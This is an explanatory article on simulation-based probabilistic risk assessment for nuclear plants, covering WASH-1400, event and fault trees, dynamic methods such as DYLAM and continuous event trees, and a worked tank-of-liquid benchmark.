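# Simulation-Based Probabilistic Risk Assessment, from Nuclear Plants to Opaque AI Systems

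## What a probabilistic risk assessment is and why simulation was added

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a structured way of estimating what can go wrong in a complex system, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Engineers developed it largely for nuclear power plants, where the most important accident, damage to the reactor core, happens too rarely to estimate its frequency by counting. They break the accident into smaller failures for which data exist, such as a pump that does not start, and combine the probabilities of those failures. In static PRA, the usual form of the method, the analyst fixes the order of events in advance and draws it as a set of trees. Simulation-based PRA, which dates from the early 1980s, replaces the drawn sequences with a model that simulates the system over time. The analyst runs the model many times, and failures, repairs and human actions occur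 at different times in each run.

### Three questions

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the field its standard definition. A risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each scenario is described by a triplet (s, p, x), where s is the scenario (one possible history of the system), p is its probability and x is the damage. The risk is the whole set of triplets. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula "probability times consequence" because it gives the same value to an accident that kills a thousand people once in a thousand years and one that kills one person every year. To distinguish rare disasters from frequent small losses, they plotted a curve showing the probability of damage at or above each level. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still characterises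 risk by the probabilities and consequences of failure scenarios.

Nobody can list every accident scenario. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category called "other" and using Bayes' theorem to estimate its frequency from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. The estimate is loose, because a few hundred years without an unforeseen accident cannot show that such accidents happen less than once in a hundred thousand years. Garrick later identified incompleteness as the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis.

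The same 1981 paper distinguishes frequency, which is how often something would happen in repeated trials, from probability, which is how confident a person is given the evidence, although "probability" is often used for both. Risk analysts now speak of aleatory uncertainty, which is chance variation in what happens (the moment a pump fails), and epistemic uncertainty, which is lack of knowledge about a fixed quantity or the right model (the pump's true failure rate). More data reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty. A full assessment reports both, in statements such as "we are 90% confident that accidents of this size occur less than once in 10,000 years".

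### Event trees, fault trees and minimal cut sets

A small example with invented numbers shows how static PRA works. Suppose a plant loses its connection to the electric grid once every ten years on average. This loss is the initiating event, the disturbance that starts the scenario. Two emergency diesel generators should then take over. If they fail, a battery powers the essential controls for a few hours, and the core is damaged unless someone restores power before the battery runs out. An event tree starts from the initiating event and branches on whether emergency power works and, if it doesn't, whether power is restored in time. Suppose emergency power fails once in 1,000 demands and the repair comes too late in 7 cases out of 1,000.

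| Emergency power | Power back before the battery is empty | Frequency per year | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Does not matter | 0.0999 | Safe |
| Fails | Yes | 0.0000993 | Safe |
| Fails | No | 0.0000007 | Core damage |

The frequency of core damage is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.007, or about 0.7 per million years.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 for emergency power comes from a fault tree, which starts from a failure and works backward to its causes. In this plant, emergency power fails if diesel A and diesel B both fail, or if the cooling-water line they share fails. An AND gate joins the two diesels, and an OR gate joins that pair to the water line. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that causes the top event, here the loss of emergency power, but would not cause it if any one of those failures were removed. This tree has two minimal cut sets, the pair of diesels and the water line.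 If each diesel fails in 3 demands out of 100 and the line in 1 out of 10,000, the total is 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.0001 = 0.001. Adding the terms double-counts cases where both cut sets occur, but this hardly matters when the probabilities are small. Models of real plants yield thousands of cut sets, and ranking them by probability shows an operator where the plant is weakest.

Multiplying 0.03 by 0.03 assumes that the diesels fail independently. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, a history prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the standard counterexample, a common-cause failure in which two pumps fail because someone maintained both of them incorrectly. If one diesel failure in twenty has a shared cause, this adds a cut set with a probability of 0.0015, and the chance of losing emergency power more than doubles, from 0.001 to about 0.0024.

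### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

The idea of calculating the chance of a disaster from a chain of small malfunctions dates to at least 1953, when the statistics director at the Hanford plutonium works proposed it in a memo. Attempts over the next two decades went badly. In the mid-1960s, a contractor estimated the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per year. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, found these numbers impossibly optimistic and, as Bartel recounts, blamed much of the error on common-cause accidents.

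In 1972 the commission tried again on a much larger scale with the Reactor Safety Study, usually known by its document number, WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, led it with Saul Levine of the commission's staff. More than 50 people spent three years on event trees and fault trees for two reactors, and the newly founded NRC published the final version in October 1975. Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. This was higher than most specialists had supposed, but the team also found that most accidents would have smaller consequences. Designers had built their safety systems around the rupture of the largest coolant pipe, whereas the team gave more weight to small leaks, ordinary disturbances such as a loss of grid power, and human error.

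In its appendix on failure data, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* treats errors of about a factor of ten as tolerable for estimating risk. But its executive summary compared reactor accidents with hurricanes and air crashes in a reassuring tone. This drew enough complaints in Congress that the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the whole study.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, accepted the method but rejected the claimed precision. They argued that event trees and fault trees implement logic, so calling them fundamentally flawed is a mistake, and that the NRC should use them more widely. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were sure that its error bounds were "greatly understated" because of thin data, some wrong statistical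 methods and the treatment of common causes. They also found the calculations so hard to follow that proper peer review was nearly impossible. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed with the interviewer that the findings might be right and that there was no way to measure whether they were.

Lewis and colleagues objected to how Rasmussen's team handled common-cause failures. The team had put bounds on these failures, but only within event trees it had already selected for other reasons. A shared cause can make a sequence likely even though the selection discarded it as negligible, and bounds within the remaining trees don't cover that sequence. Lewis and colleagues thought the best protection was to deal directly with causes that can strike many systems at once, such as fires, earthquakes, floods and human error.

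On 22 March 1975, while WASH-1400 was in draft, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama knocked out a range of safety systems that were supposed to be independent. Siu, in *Dynamic PRA for Nuclear Power Plants*, a paper for NRC staff, notes that WASH-1400 gained its quick and limited fire analysis only after this event. Four relief valves at Browns Ferry had stopped working after five and a half hours, and the WASH-1400 team asked how likely they had been to fail sooner, when the reactor was hotter. The team wrongly assumed that the valves failed at random with a mean time of five and a half hours, which gives a 63% chance of earlier failure. The valves ran on compressed air and stopped because their shared tank had run empty, so the right answer required a model of the tank. Lewis and colleagues remarked that, by the team's reasoning, a car that went 250 miles on one tank of petrol would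 have about one chance in seven of going 500 miles on the next.

WASH-1400 also had errors that made its risk estimates too high. The staff at Browns Ferry saved the reactor by improvising, and the reviewers thought it quite likely that WASH-1400 gave too little credit for such improvisation.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Two months later the core of Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small loss of coolant that its operators misread, the type of accident the study had tried to draw attention to. The method recovered its standing, and in December 1990 the NRC published a successor, NUREG-1150. It covered five plants instead of two and extended the analysis to fires and earthquakes for some of them. Where data were missing, panels of experts supplied probability distributions, and the analysts carried these through to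 the final results by repeated sampling. Because the peer review in 1975 had been weak, the NRC set up a committee of outside specialists in June 1989 to examine the new study before its final publication. The two studies' core-melt estimates were close, with overlapping uncertainty bands. Common causes remained important enough to study separately, and to isolate their share, NRC's *Issue 145* set the common-cause terms to zero in the dominant cut sets of four of the NUREG-1150 assessments.

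### Predictions and the accident record

When Lewis and colleagues wrote, large commercial reactors had run for some 300 reactor-years without a core melt. That record puts an upper limit of about one melt per 100 reactor-years on the frequency, at 95% confidence, because at that rate the chance of seeing no melts in 300 reactor-years is exp(-3), or about 5%. Rasmussen's figure was 200 times lower than this limit, and the difference was based entirely on the event and fault trees. Panel member Frank von Hippel doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the true probability is well below the limit set by experience.

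Near misses provide more data than meltdowns. In 1982 the NRC released a study of accident precursors, events that had taken a plant part of the way toward core damage. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, the analysts screened 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors. They judged 52 of these significant, ranking Three Mile Island first and Browns Ferry second. The contractor, Science Applications, concluded that the probabilities in WASH-1400 were too low. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, replied that the contractor's figures were about 30 times too high. EPRI, the utilities' research institute, had already defended the WASH-1400 estimates against the Lewis review. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concludes that the estimates were too low by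 a factor of less than 4 at most, and were most likely too high.

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At Rasmussen's rate of 1 core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, one would expect a single melt. Three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have destroyed or badly damaged five cores. Defenders of the method can answer that the estimate described two American reactors of the 1970s, and that Chernobyl was a very different design. Three events are also a small sample, statistically compatible with any rate from about 1 accident in 32,000 reactor-years to 1 in 2,300, a range that includes Rasmussen's figure. Operators changed their plants after each accident, though Siu notes that practitioners have long disagreed about how much such changes should lower a risk estimate. Robert Budnitz, who sat on the Lewis panel, judged forty years later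 that the frequencies were "more or less right", Bartel reports.

Critics point out that a single tsunami led to core damage in three reactors at Fukushima, a common-cause failure across a whole site, and that WASH-1400 had dismissed tsunamis as a negligible risk for plants designed to withstand them. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), plant assessments lower their risk estimates by assuming that ageing does no damage, that reactor vessels cannot fail, and that workers make fewer mistakes than operating experience shows. The operating record rules out the 10⁻⁸ estimated in the 1960s, but it cannot distinguish 1 in 20,000 from 1 in 5,000 or check the much lower figures that designers now compute for some new reactors.

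### Why timing matters

In the small event tree above, the repair came too late in 7 cases out of 1,000. That number depends on an assumption about timing. Siu gives the usual formula for the probability of failure as P(T_R > T_A), where T_R is the time the repair requires and T_A is the time available. A typical static PRA treats T_R as random and T_A as a single number.

Suppose the repair time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 hour, so the chance of still being without power after t hours is exp(-t). If the battery lasts exactly 5 hours, the failure probability is exp(-5), or 0.7%. Now suppose the battery is equally likely to last any time from 2 to 8 hours. The average life is still 5 hours, but the failure probability is now the average of exp(-t) over that range, (exp(-2) - exp(-8))/6, or 2.2%, about three times as high. The plant fails in 13.5% of cases when the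 battery lasts 2 hours and almost never when it lasts 8, so long-lived batteries lower the average risk by less than short-lived ones raise it. Batteries that last less than 3 hours are a sixth of the total but account for nearly two-thirds of the failures.

What the 2.2% means depends on why the battery life is uncertain. If it varies by chance from one blackout to the next, the uncertainty is aleatory and 2.2% is the long-run failure rate. If the battery has one fixed life that nobody has measured, the uncertainty is epistemic. The true failure rate is then between 0.03% and 13.5%, and an engineer could find it by testing the battery.

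Static PRA can handle all of this without a simulation. As Siu stresses, it does treat time, but indirectly. Analysts use separate physical calculations to decide how many pumps must run, and for how long, to count as success. They also divide recovery into a few time windows, each with its own branch. A careful analyst could put the 2.2% straight into the tree. The approach becomes awkward when the times depend on one another. Operators can switch off non-essential equipment to make the battery last longer, which gives the repair crew more time, but the same people may be needed for both jobs. Lewis and colleagues had already listed time windows among the things that are hard to build into event trees, along with valves that leak instead of failing outright and fires that may be small or large. Siu adds that in all three major accidents operators took a harmful action in response to, or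 in the context of, what the plant was doing. At Three Mile Island, for example, they throttled the flow of emergency cooling water.

### What a simulation-based assessment contains

Every simulation-based PRA has four parts. The first is the system state, which is everything the model tracks: which components work, what the operators are doing, and the values of process variables (continuous physical quantities such as temperature or battery charge). The second is a set of rules for how the state changes. Some are physical (the battery drains while the diesel is idle) and some are random (a running diesel may stop at any moment). The third is a scenario generator, which determines which random events happen in each run. The fourth is a measure of consequence, which classifies the outcome, for instance by whether the core overheated.

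Siu describes a model of this kind for a plant with two diesels, in which each battery starts to drain only when its own diesel has failed, while crews work on the grid connection and the diesels in parallel. In one possible run, each battery lasts five hours and the grid fails at hour 0. Diesel B does not start, so its battery begins to drain immediately. Diesel A runs for three hours and stops, so its battery will last until hour 8. The grid comes back after six and a half hours, and the core is safe. A tree that started a single five-hour clock when the grid failed would have counted this run as core damage. Simplified timing can therefore overstate risk as well as understate it. An engineer who knew the plant's electrical system but had little simulation experience built the model in a general-purpose simulation language.

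Most of the nuclear literature calls the approach dynamic PRA. Other names for the same or closely related ideas are integrated deterministic-probabilistic safety assessment, integrated safety assessment and computational risk assessment. Siu supported the approach and expected it to gain general acceptance eventually, but he knew of no current decision about an American plant that relied on the tools then under development. He also warned other supporters that more detail does not guarantee more accuracy. At one plant, a worker stepped on a gas line to reach something overhead, broke it and caused an explosion. A simulation can produce that accident only if the modeler has included the gas line and the possibility of someone standing on it, so a dynamic PRA needs Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category as much as a static PRA does.

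### Crude Monte Carlo and its cost

The simplest generator of scenarios is crude Monte Carlo. The computer draws every random quantity from its distribution, runs the model to the end and records whether the accident occurred. After N runs, the number of accidents divided by N is the estimate of the probability p. Each run contributes a 1 or a 0, so the standard deviation of the estimate is √(p(1-p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

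relative error = √((1-p)/(pN))

Estimating p in the battery example, where it is 2.2%, to within a relative error of 10% takes about 4,300 runs, which a laptop finishes almost at once. For an accident with a probability of one in a million, the same precision takes about 100 million runs. If the physical model needs one minute per run, that is 190 years on a single processor. Halving the error quadruples the time. Stopping early is dangerous because there is still a 37% chance of seeing no accident in a million runs, which may look like good news.

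These figures follow from the rule of thumb that a 10% error requires about 100 observed accidents, however rare the accident is. Analysts therefore look for ways to observe more accidents per run. Dynamic event trees split a simulation in two wherever something may or may not fail and track the probability of each branch. Importance sampling makes failures artificially common and corrects for it afterwards. Epistemic uncertainty increases the number of runs needed. An analyst who wants to know how p changes with an uncertain failure rate has to repeat the calculation for each plausible value, a procedure called nested sampling. With crude Monte Carlo, a hundred values would require 10 billion runs instead of 100 million.

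## The controlled tank, where the timing of failures decides the outcome

Researchers tested the first simulation-based methods on a tank of liquid, a system much smaller than a nuclear plant. The tank has three units, usually two inlet pumps and an outlet valve, and controls that switch them to keep the level between limits. Any unit may stick open or shut (for a pump, on or off), and the accident ends when the tank overflows or runs dry. The physics takes a line of arithmetic, so when two analysts get different answers, they can usually find out why. Tunc Aldemir of Ohio State University published the problem in 1987 with the liquid level as its only process variable. Others later added a heater and tracked the temperature as well, as *Predictive maintenance for the heated hold-up tank* (2012) recounts.

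### The same failure at different levels

Suppose the outlet valve sticks shut while a pump keeps running, and the level rises 0.1 m an hour. The repair time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 hours. If the level is 1 m below the rim when the valve sticks, the crew has 10 hours to repair it, and the tank overflows with probability exp(-10/5), or 13.5%. If the level is 0.5 m below the rim, the crew has 5 hours and the probability is exp(-5/5), or 36.8%. In general, the probability of overflow is exp(-d/(vT)), where d is the distance from the level to the rim when the valve sticks, v is the speed at which the level rises and T is the mean repair time.

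An event tree needs a single probability for the branch "valve repaired in time". An analyst can choose one that suits a typical level, but the level depends on what has happened before. Suppose the tank starts with 1 m of margin, the crew frees a stuck valve after 5 hours, and the flows balance again. The level is now half a metre higher, so if the valve sticks a second time the risk is 36.8%, even though the valve and the crew are no worse than before.

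Siu, Acosta and Rasmussen (1989), in *Physical Dependencies in Accident Sequence Analysis*, use the term "physical dependency" for cases where one failure changes a process variable and that variable changes the chance of another failure. At Three Mile Island, the operators throttled the emergency cooling because a stuck-open relief valve had made the water level in the pressurizer rise. Siu and his co-authors searched the NRC's collections of accident precursors for similar cases. From the 169 precursors of 1969 to 1979, they kept the 27 that happened during operation and involved at least two safety systems, and found one physical dependency, at Three Mile Island. They found four among 24 events from 1985. They concluded that static trees were probably adequate for the scenarios a plant is likely to experience, but perhaps not for finding its most dangerous ones. They were cautious because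 the people who wrote up the precursors had not been looking for such dependencies.

### A pump with half the flow

*A Simulation Model for Dynamic System Availability Analysis* (Deoss and Siu, 1989) works through a version of the tank in enough detail to show how the timing of failures affects the outcome. The level starts at zero. The controls act when it rises or falls by 1 m, and the tank overflows at 3 m above zero or runs dry at 3 m below. An outlet and a main inlet are normally open and balance each other, while a backup inlet is normally closed. The mean time to failure is 320 hours for the outlet, 219 for the main inlet and 175 for the backup, and failed units are not repaired. A unit that fails sticks in the opposite position to the one the controls require at that moment, so the outlet sticks shut if it should be open.

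No single failure empties or floods the tank, because the other two units compensate. What happens next depends on which unit failed first:

- If the outlet fails first (23% of cases), it sticks shut and the tank eventually overflows.
- If the backup inlet fails first (43%), it sticks open. The controls close the main inlet, and the next failure causes an overflow.
- If the main inlet fails first (34%), the level drops to the lower set point and then oscillates around it, as the controls alternately open the backup inlet to fill the tank and the outlet to drain it.

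In the oscillating tank, a unit that fails while the level is rising leads to dry-out, and a unit that fails while the level is falling leads to overflow. With equal flows, the level rises half the time and falls the other half. The tank therefore runs dry in half of 34%, or 17%, of all cases and overflows in the other 83%.

Deoss and Siu then halved the flow of the backup inlet and kept every failure rate the same. Filling now takes twice as long as draining, so two-thirds of the failures in an oscillating tank happen while the level is rising. After a first failure of the main inlet, the share of dry-outs rises from 50% to 77%. A backup inlet that sticks open no longer guarantees an overflow, because its flow is too small to keep up with the outlet. The overall dry-out probability nearly doubles from the original 17%, to 30% according to their text or 33% if the sequence probabilities they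 list are added up.

A fault tree built from the failure rates alone would not show this change, since none of the rates changed. An analyst who noticed the oscillation could work out the two-thirds separately and add it to the tree by hand. Deoss and Siu did something close to that when they checked their simulation against small Markov chains (models in which the next change depends only on the present state), with 16 states for the first case and 19 for the second. The chains assumed that the level always settles after one failure before the next occurs. The level needs at most about 3.5 hours to settle, and two units failed within the same hour in only 13 of 1,000 simulated histories. The assumption would be much less accurate for a system whose components fail about as fast as its process variables change.

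Another remedy is to draw a bigger tree, with headings for the level and repeated headings for events that can recur. Siu and colleagues tried this on Aldemir's tank. A diagram of everything that could follow the failure of one pump needed about 30 boxes, and a conventional tree was larger. Trees of this kind were used for real plants in NUREG-1150, whose containment analyses had between 49 and 107 headings. But the analyst still has to decide in advance how many times a loop may repeat, and adding one more process variable or component multiplies the number of branches.

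### DYLAM: a tree that the simulator grows

Amendola and Reina (1981) proposed linking the logic of accident sequences to a simulation of the physics in *Event Sequences and Consequence Spectrum*, using a fast breeder reactor accident as their example. In 1984, they implemented the idea in a computer code, DYLAM-1 (Dynamic Logical Analytical Methodology). The code had reached its third version by 1996, when Cojazzi published *The DYLAM approach for the dynamic reliability analysis of systems*.

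The analyst first lists the states of each component and writes equations that connect those states to the process variables. The program starts from the initial state and advances the equations in small time steps. Whenever a component may change state, the program splits the simulation into two copies, and the component fails in one and stays in its current state in the other. The program records the probability of each copy's history. It follows all the copies until they reach an end state or run out of time, then adds up the probabilities of those that ended in a given outcome, such as overflow. These branching simulations form a dynamic event tree, whose sequences come from the physics and the branching rules. The analyst doesn't have to decide beforehand how many pumps count as success, because the simulated level shows whether the tank overflowed.

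Siu and colleagues applied these steps to the tank for the first 2,700 minutes (45 hours). They let a component branch each time its reliability had fallen by a set fraction, which happened every 700 minutes for the valve, every 810 minutes for the first pump and every 915 minutes for the second. The valve and the first pump could each fail at three moments or not at all, and the second pump at two moments or not at all. That allows at most 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 histories, but there were only 38 because some ended early. Of these, 17 ended in overflow, 5 ended in dry-out, and the other 16 were still within limits at 2,700 minutes.

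Such coarse branching puts a failure hours away from when it would really occur. Finer branching quickly takes much more computation. With one branching point an hour for 1,000 hours, three components that can each fail once have 1,001³ possible histories, or about a billion. DYLAM therefore has cut-off rules that can drop a history when its probability falls below a threshold or when it contains more than a set number of failures.

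Parhizkar (2022), in *Simulation-based Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, lists the resulting underestimate of the failure probability as a limitation of the method, and it can be severe. With hourly branching in Deoss and Siu's tank, each unit has a roughly 0.3% to 0.6% chance of failing in any given hour. A history in which two named units fail at two named hours then has a probability of at most about 0.00003. A threshold of 0.0001 would therefore delete every history that ends in overflow, and the program would report a probability of zero for an outcome that eventually occurs in 83% of cases. An analyst can guard against this by adding up the probabilities of all the dropped histories, which gives an upper limit on the underestimate.

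Siu and colleagues did not think the existing cut-offs were enough for a nuclear plant. They chose to develop DYLAM anyway, partly because they expected computers to get cheaper. They also wanted a method that keeps a record of each scenario's whole history, since what operators do next may depend on everything they have seen so far.

### Dividing the level into cells

Aldemir's own method avoids separate histories. It divides the range of each process variable into intervals, or cells, and defines a system state as one cell plus one combination of working and failed components. In the simplest version of the tank there are three cells (low, normal and high) and eight component combinations, which makes 24 states besides overflow and dry-out. The whole calculation is then one equation, applied over and over:

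P(t) = M · P(t - Δt)

P(t) is the list of probabilities of being in each state at time t, Δt is the time step, and each entry of the matrix M is the probability of moving from one state to another during that step. To fill in M, the analyst assumes that the level is equally likely to be anywhere in its cell and uses the flow equations to calculate where it ends up. If the normal cell is 2 m high and the level rises 0.6 m in an hour, 30% of the starting points cross into the high cell. The analyst multiplies this fraction by the probability that the components change state in the same hour.

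Histories that reach the same state merge, so the number of states stays fixed however long the calculation runs. The calculation also takes no more work for an accident with a probability of one in a billion than for a common one, which is an advantage over random sampling.

The weakness is the assumption about the level inside a cell. The stuck outlet shows how much it can matter. With 1 m of margin the exact probability of overflow is 13.5%. If the analyst divides that metre into n equal cells and uses a short time step, the method gives (1 + 2/n)⁻ⁿ instead:

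| Number of cells | Calculated probability of overflow |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% |
| 2 | 25.0% |
| 10 | 16.2% |
| 100 | 13.8% |

Probability moves upward too fast, because a level that has just entered a cell already has some chance of leaving it at the top. Smaller cells fix this, but the total number of states is the product of the cell counts for all variables and the state counts for all components. If each of the tank's three units has four states (on, off, stuck on, stuck off), there are 64 combinations. With 100 cells each for level and temperature, that makes 640,000 states, and M has about 400 billion entries, most of them zero.

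Siu and colleagues also objected that the method bases the next step only on the present state, so it treats a crew that has just watched a relief valve open five times the same as a crew that has seen nothing unusual. This limitation was easier to accept for automatic equipment, and researchers later applied the method to digital control software.

### Continuous event trees

Devooght and Smidts (1992) dropped the cells and the fixed branching times altogether. In their theory of continuous event trees, the system follows a deterministic path until a component fails, a control acts or a person makes an error, and then it switches to a different path. They derived equations for the joint probability density of the process variables and the component states. In a standard form, with one equation for each component state i, these are:

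∂π(x,i,t)/∂t = -∇·[f_i(x) π(x,i,t)] - λ_i(x) π(x,i,t) + Σ_{j≠i} λ_{ji}(x) π(x,j,t)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the list of process variables, such as level and temperature, and t is time.
- i is a combination of component states, for example "outlet stuck shut, first pump on, second pump off".
- π(x,i,t) is the probability density of finding the system at x and in component state i at time t.
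- f_i(x) is the physical model. It gives the speed at which the process variables change when the components are in state i, so that dx/dt = f_i(x).
- λ_{ji}(x) is the rate at which the components switch from state j to state i. It may depend on x, as when heat makes a pump fail sooner.
- λ_i(x) is the total rate of leaving state i.

The first term on the right moves probability along the physical paths (∇· is the divergence, the net outflow from a point). The second removes histories that leave component state i, and the third adds those that arrive from other states. Extra conditions at the set points move probability instantly from one component state to another, for instance when the level reaches the upper limit and a pump switches off.

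These equations have a simple solution for the stuck outlet. Only one path matters, and the only way to leave it is repair, at a rate of λ = 0.2 per hour. All the probability on this path is concentrated at a single water level, which rises at f = 0.1 m an hour, and the probability shrinks as exp(-0.2t). After 10 hours the level has risen 1 m and 13.5% of the probability is left.

Izquierdo, Melendez and Devooght (1996) proved that classical event trees follow rigorously from the theory only if every transition happens at a set point, meaning that it depends only on the values of the process variables at that instant. A relief valve that either opens or fails to open when the pressure reaches a limit meets this condition, but a pump that may stop at any moment does not, nor does a repair that may finish at any moment. The same paper gives approximate formulas for when equipment responds after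 a random delay.

Analysts can rarely solve the equations directly. The tank has 64 of them, each over one or two process variables. A model with ten process variables and 100 grid points for each would need 10²⁰ values for every component state. The density also has sharp edges and isolated points, which numerical grids tend to smear. In a real plant model, f_i(x) is usually a large simulation code that nobody can write as a formula. Crude Monte Carlo only requires analysts to run that code, and its relative error does not grow with the number of process variables.

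The tank can be modelled as a piecewise deterministic Markov process, a system that follows a deterministic path between random jumps. Mark Davis introduced these processes in the 1980s, with queues, inventories and maintenance among the intended uses. In *Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Dynamic Reliability*, Zhang, Gonzalez and colleagues used the theory to simulate the tank without time steps. For each history, their program draws a random failure time for every working unit and calculates when the level will next reach a limit. It moves directly to the earliest of these times, updates the level and temperature, sets the units to their new states and repeats. Because they had exact formulas for the level and temperature between jumps, the only remaining error is sampling error.

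### Where the published results agree

Deoss and Siu compared three methods on their tank: their own simulation, the small Markov chains and Aldemir's cells. With equal flows, the chains matched Aldemir's results almost exactly, and the simulation was very close to both. With 1,000 histories, the simulation's sampling error for the overflow probability is a little over one percentage point. After they halved the backup flow, the results agreed less well with Aldemir's, which they attributed to a different definition of "failed". In Aldemir's version, a failed unit is always in the wrong position for the current level, so a pump that has failed "off" can start running when the level rises, whereas in theirs it stays off.

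Zhang and colleagues used a slightly different tank. The level starts at 7 m, the controls act at 6 m and 8 m, the limits are 4 m and 10 m, and a failing unit is equally likely to stick on or off. They first ran it without heat and compared their program with a Petri net (a graph in which tokens move from place to place as events occur). A simple hand calculation is a third check. The tank overflows if both pumps stick on, or if the valve sticks shut and at least one pump sticks on. It runs dry if both pumps stick off and the valve sticks open. If the published failure rates apply to each way of sticking separately, the mean times to failure are 219, 175 and 320 hours, and the probabilities are as follows.

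| Hours | Overflow: Zhang and colleagues' process | Overflow: Petri net | Overflow: by hand | Dry-out: Zhang and colleagues' process | Dry-out: Petri net | Dry-out: by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 21.3% | 20.2% | 20.3% | 2.6% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 600 | 43.9% | 43.8% | 43.7% | 9.7% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 48.6% | 48.6% | 48.6% | 11.8% | 11.8% | 11.8% |

The agreement is good evidence that both programs work, but it doesn't show that this version of the tank requires them, because the hand calculation ignores the order of the failures and the few hours the level takes to move. The timing hardly matters when a unit sticks on or off at random, regardless of the level. It mattered in Deoss and Siu's version because the level determined which way a unit would fail.

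Timing matters again when the tank is heated, because the failure rates rise with temperature. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, the rates are about 1.5 times their 20 °C value at the starting temperature of 31 °C, and 80 times that value at 100 °C. Reaching 100 °C counts as a third end state. Fresh liquid keeps the tank cool. If both pumps are off and the valve is shut, a tank filled to 7 m heats from 31 °C to 100 °C in about 20 hours, so this combination, harmless without the heater, now leads to an accident. Zhang and colleagues plotted their results against published curves from a continuous-time version of the cell method and from earlier Monte Carlo work, but gave no figures for the differences.

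Codetta-Raiteri and Bobbio, in *Evaluation of a benchmark on dynamic reliability via Fluid Stochastic Petri Nets*, simulated the heated tank with a Petri net that can hold continuous quantities. At 1,000 hours they found 55.3% overflow, 19.2% dry-out and 6.8% overheating. These results are compatible with the others, because their model gives the controller a 20% chance of failing to carry out each order. With a reliable controller, overflow could never exceed 50% or dry-out 12.5%, since only four of the eight ways the three units can stick lead to overflow and only one leads to dry-out. Their overheating probability stays below 0.1% for the first 500 hours, which is hard to reconcile with a closed tank that overheats in 20 hours and suggests that their heater is much weaker. In the published comparisons of the tank, the larger disagreements seem to come more from how people described the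 equipment than from their choice of method.

### Computing time and rare failures

In 1989 Deoss and Siu's simulation took 2 hours and 50 minutes on a personal computer to run 1,000 histories with equal flows. The version with the weaker backup pump took 4 hours and 43 minutes because the tank's level oscillated more often. Zhang and colleagues later ran 1,000 histories of the heated tank in about a second, and a million in under 17 minutes. Running a thousand times as many histories cut the estimated relative error for one of the end states from 1.75% to 0.13%, a factor of about 13.

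Crude Monte Carlo is practical when the tank fails in half of all histories. Real safety systems fail far less often, and Galtier and Garnier (2021), in *Rare Event Simulation for Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes*, call the method inefficient for them. They worked on power-generation systems modelled with PyCATSHOO, a tool from the French utility EDF, and described two alternatives. Importance sampling changes the model to make failures more common, and the difficulty is choosing how to change it. The other method does not change the model. It runs many simulations side by side and at intervals selects the ones that look closest to failure, so the analyst needs a good measure of closeness.

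*Adaptive importance sampling based on fault tree analysis for piecewise deterministic Markov* (2022) uses the fault tree to make the first choice, for a pool that stores spent nuclear fuel. The model tracks the water's temperature and level, and has 15 components, each active, inactive or broken, which allows more than 14 million combinations. A minimal path set is a smallest group of components that can keep the system working on its own. The components can no longer keep the pool safe once every path set contains a broken one, or equivalently, once all the components of some minimal cut set have broken. The sampling can therefore use the number of path sets with a broken component to measure how close a history is to that point, and speed up failures accordingly. The paper uses this method rather than steering histories toward particular cut sets because, in a system that runs in continuous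 time, it seems more natural to control how fast failures come than which come first. Whether the water boils away still depends on the simulated physics, since the static tree only guides the sampling.

### Starting from the random process

In *Reassessing Nuclear Risk Assessment Using Marked Point Processes and Discrete-Event Simulation*, a paper for a conference in July 2026, Kee and Cheng propose describing a whole plant as a single marked point process. This is a series of events at random times, each with a label that records what happened, such as a pump failure, a test or a repair. Accidents are some of the events in the simulated series. The simulation produces a distribution of the time until an accident over the period for which the plant will run, whereas a classical assessment gives a long-run average frequency.

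Kee and Cheng criticise most existing dynamic methods for keeping the logic of event trees and simulating scenarios within it. This criticism applies more to DYLAM than to the equations of Devooght and Smidts, which already describe an explicit random process. Kee and Cheng's main addition is a model of maintenance, in which a repair may restore a component only partly, or leave it better than new because the staff found and removed the cause of the failure.

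They use this to argue that static assessments overstate common-cause failures, because staff usually find a shared defect during a test or inspection and correct it before an accident requires all the redundant equipment to work at once. The argument is plausible for defects that show up in tests, such as a maintenance error that affects two pumps. It is weaker when the initiating event is itself the shared cause, as with the fire at Browns Ferry or the tsunami at Fukushima, because no earlier test would have found a defect to remove.

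Kee and Cheng acknowledge that simulating rare accidents takes a lot of computing, and that regulators are used to simpler numbers. Getting enough data may be a harder problem. The tank model needs three failure rates and three flow rates. A plant model of the kind they propose also needs data on how failure rates change with time, how long repairs take and how often a repair removes the fault. Standard reliability databases often lack information on how failures depend on one another, and Kee and Cheng expect that analysts will need to use the plants' own maintenance records.

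## A ruptured steam generator tube and the operators who respond

Automatic controls ran the tank of liquid, but a nuclear plant also has human operators, whose actions depend on what they think has gone wrong. A ruptured steam generator tube became an early test case for simulating operators because the damage depends heavily on how soon they recognise the accident.

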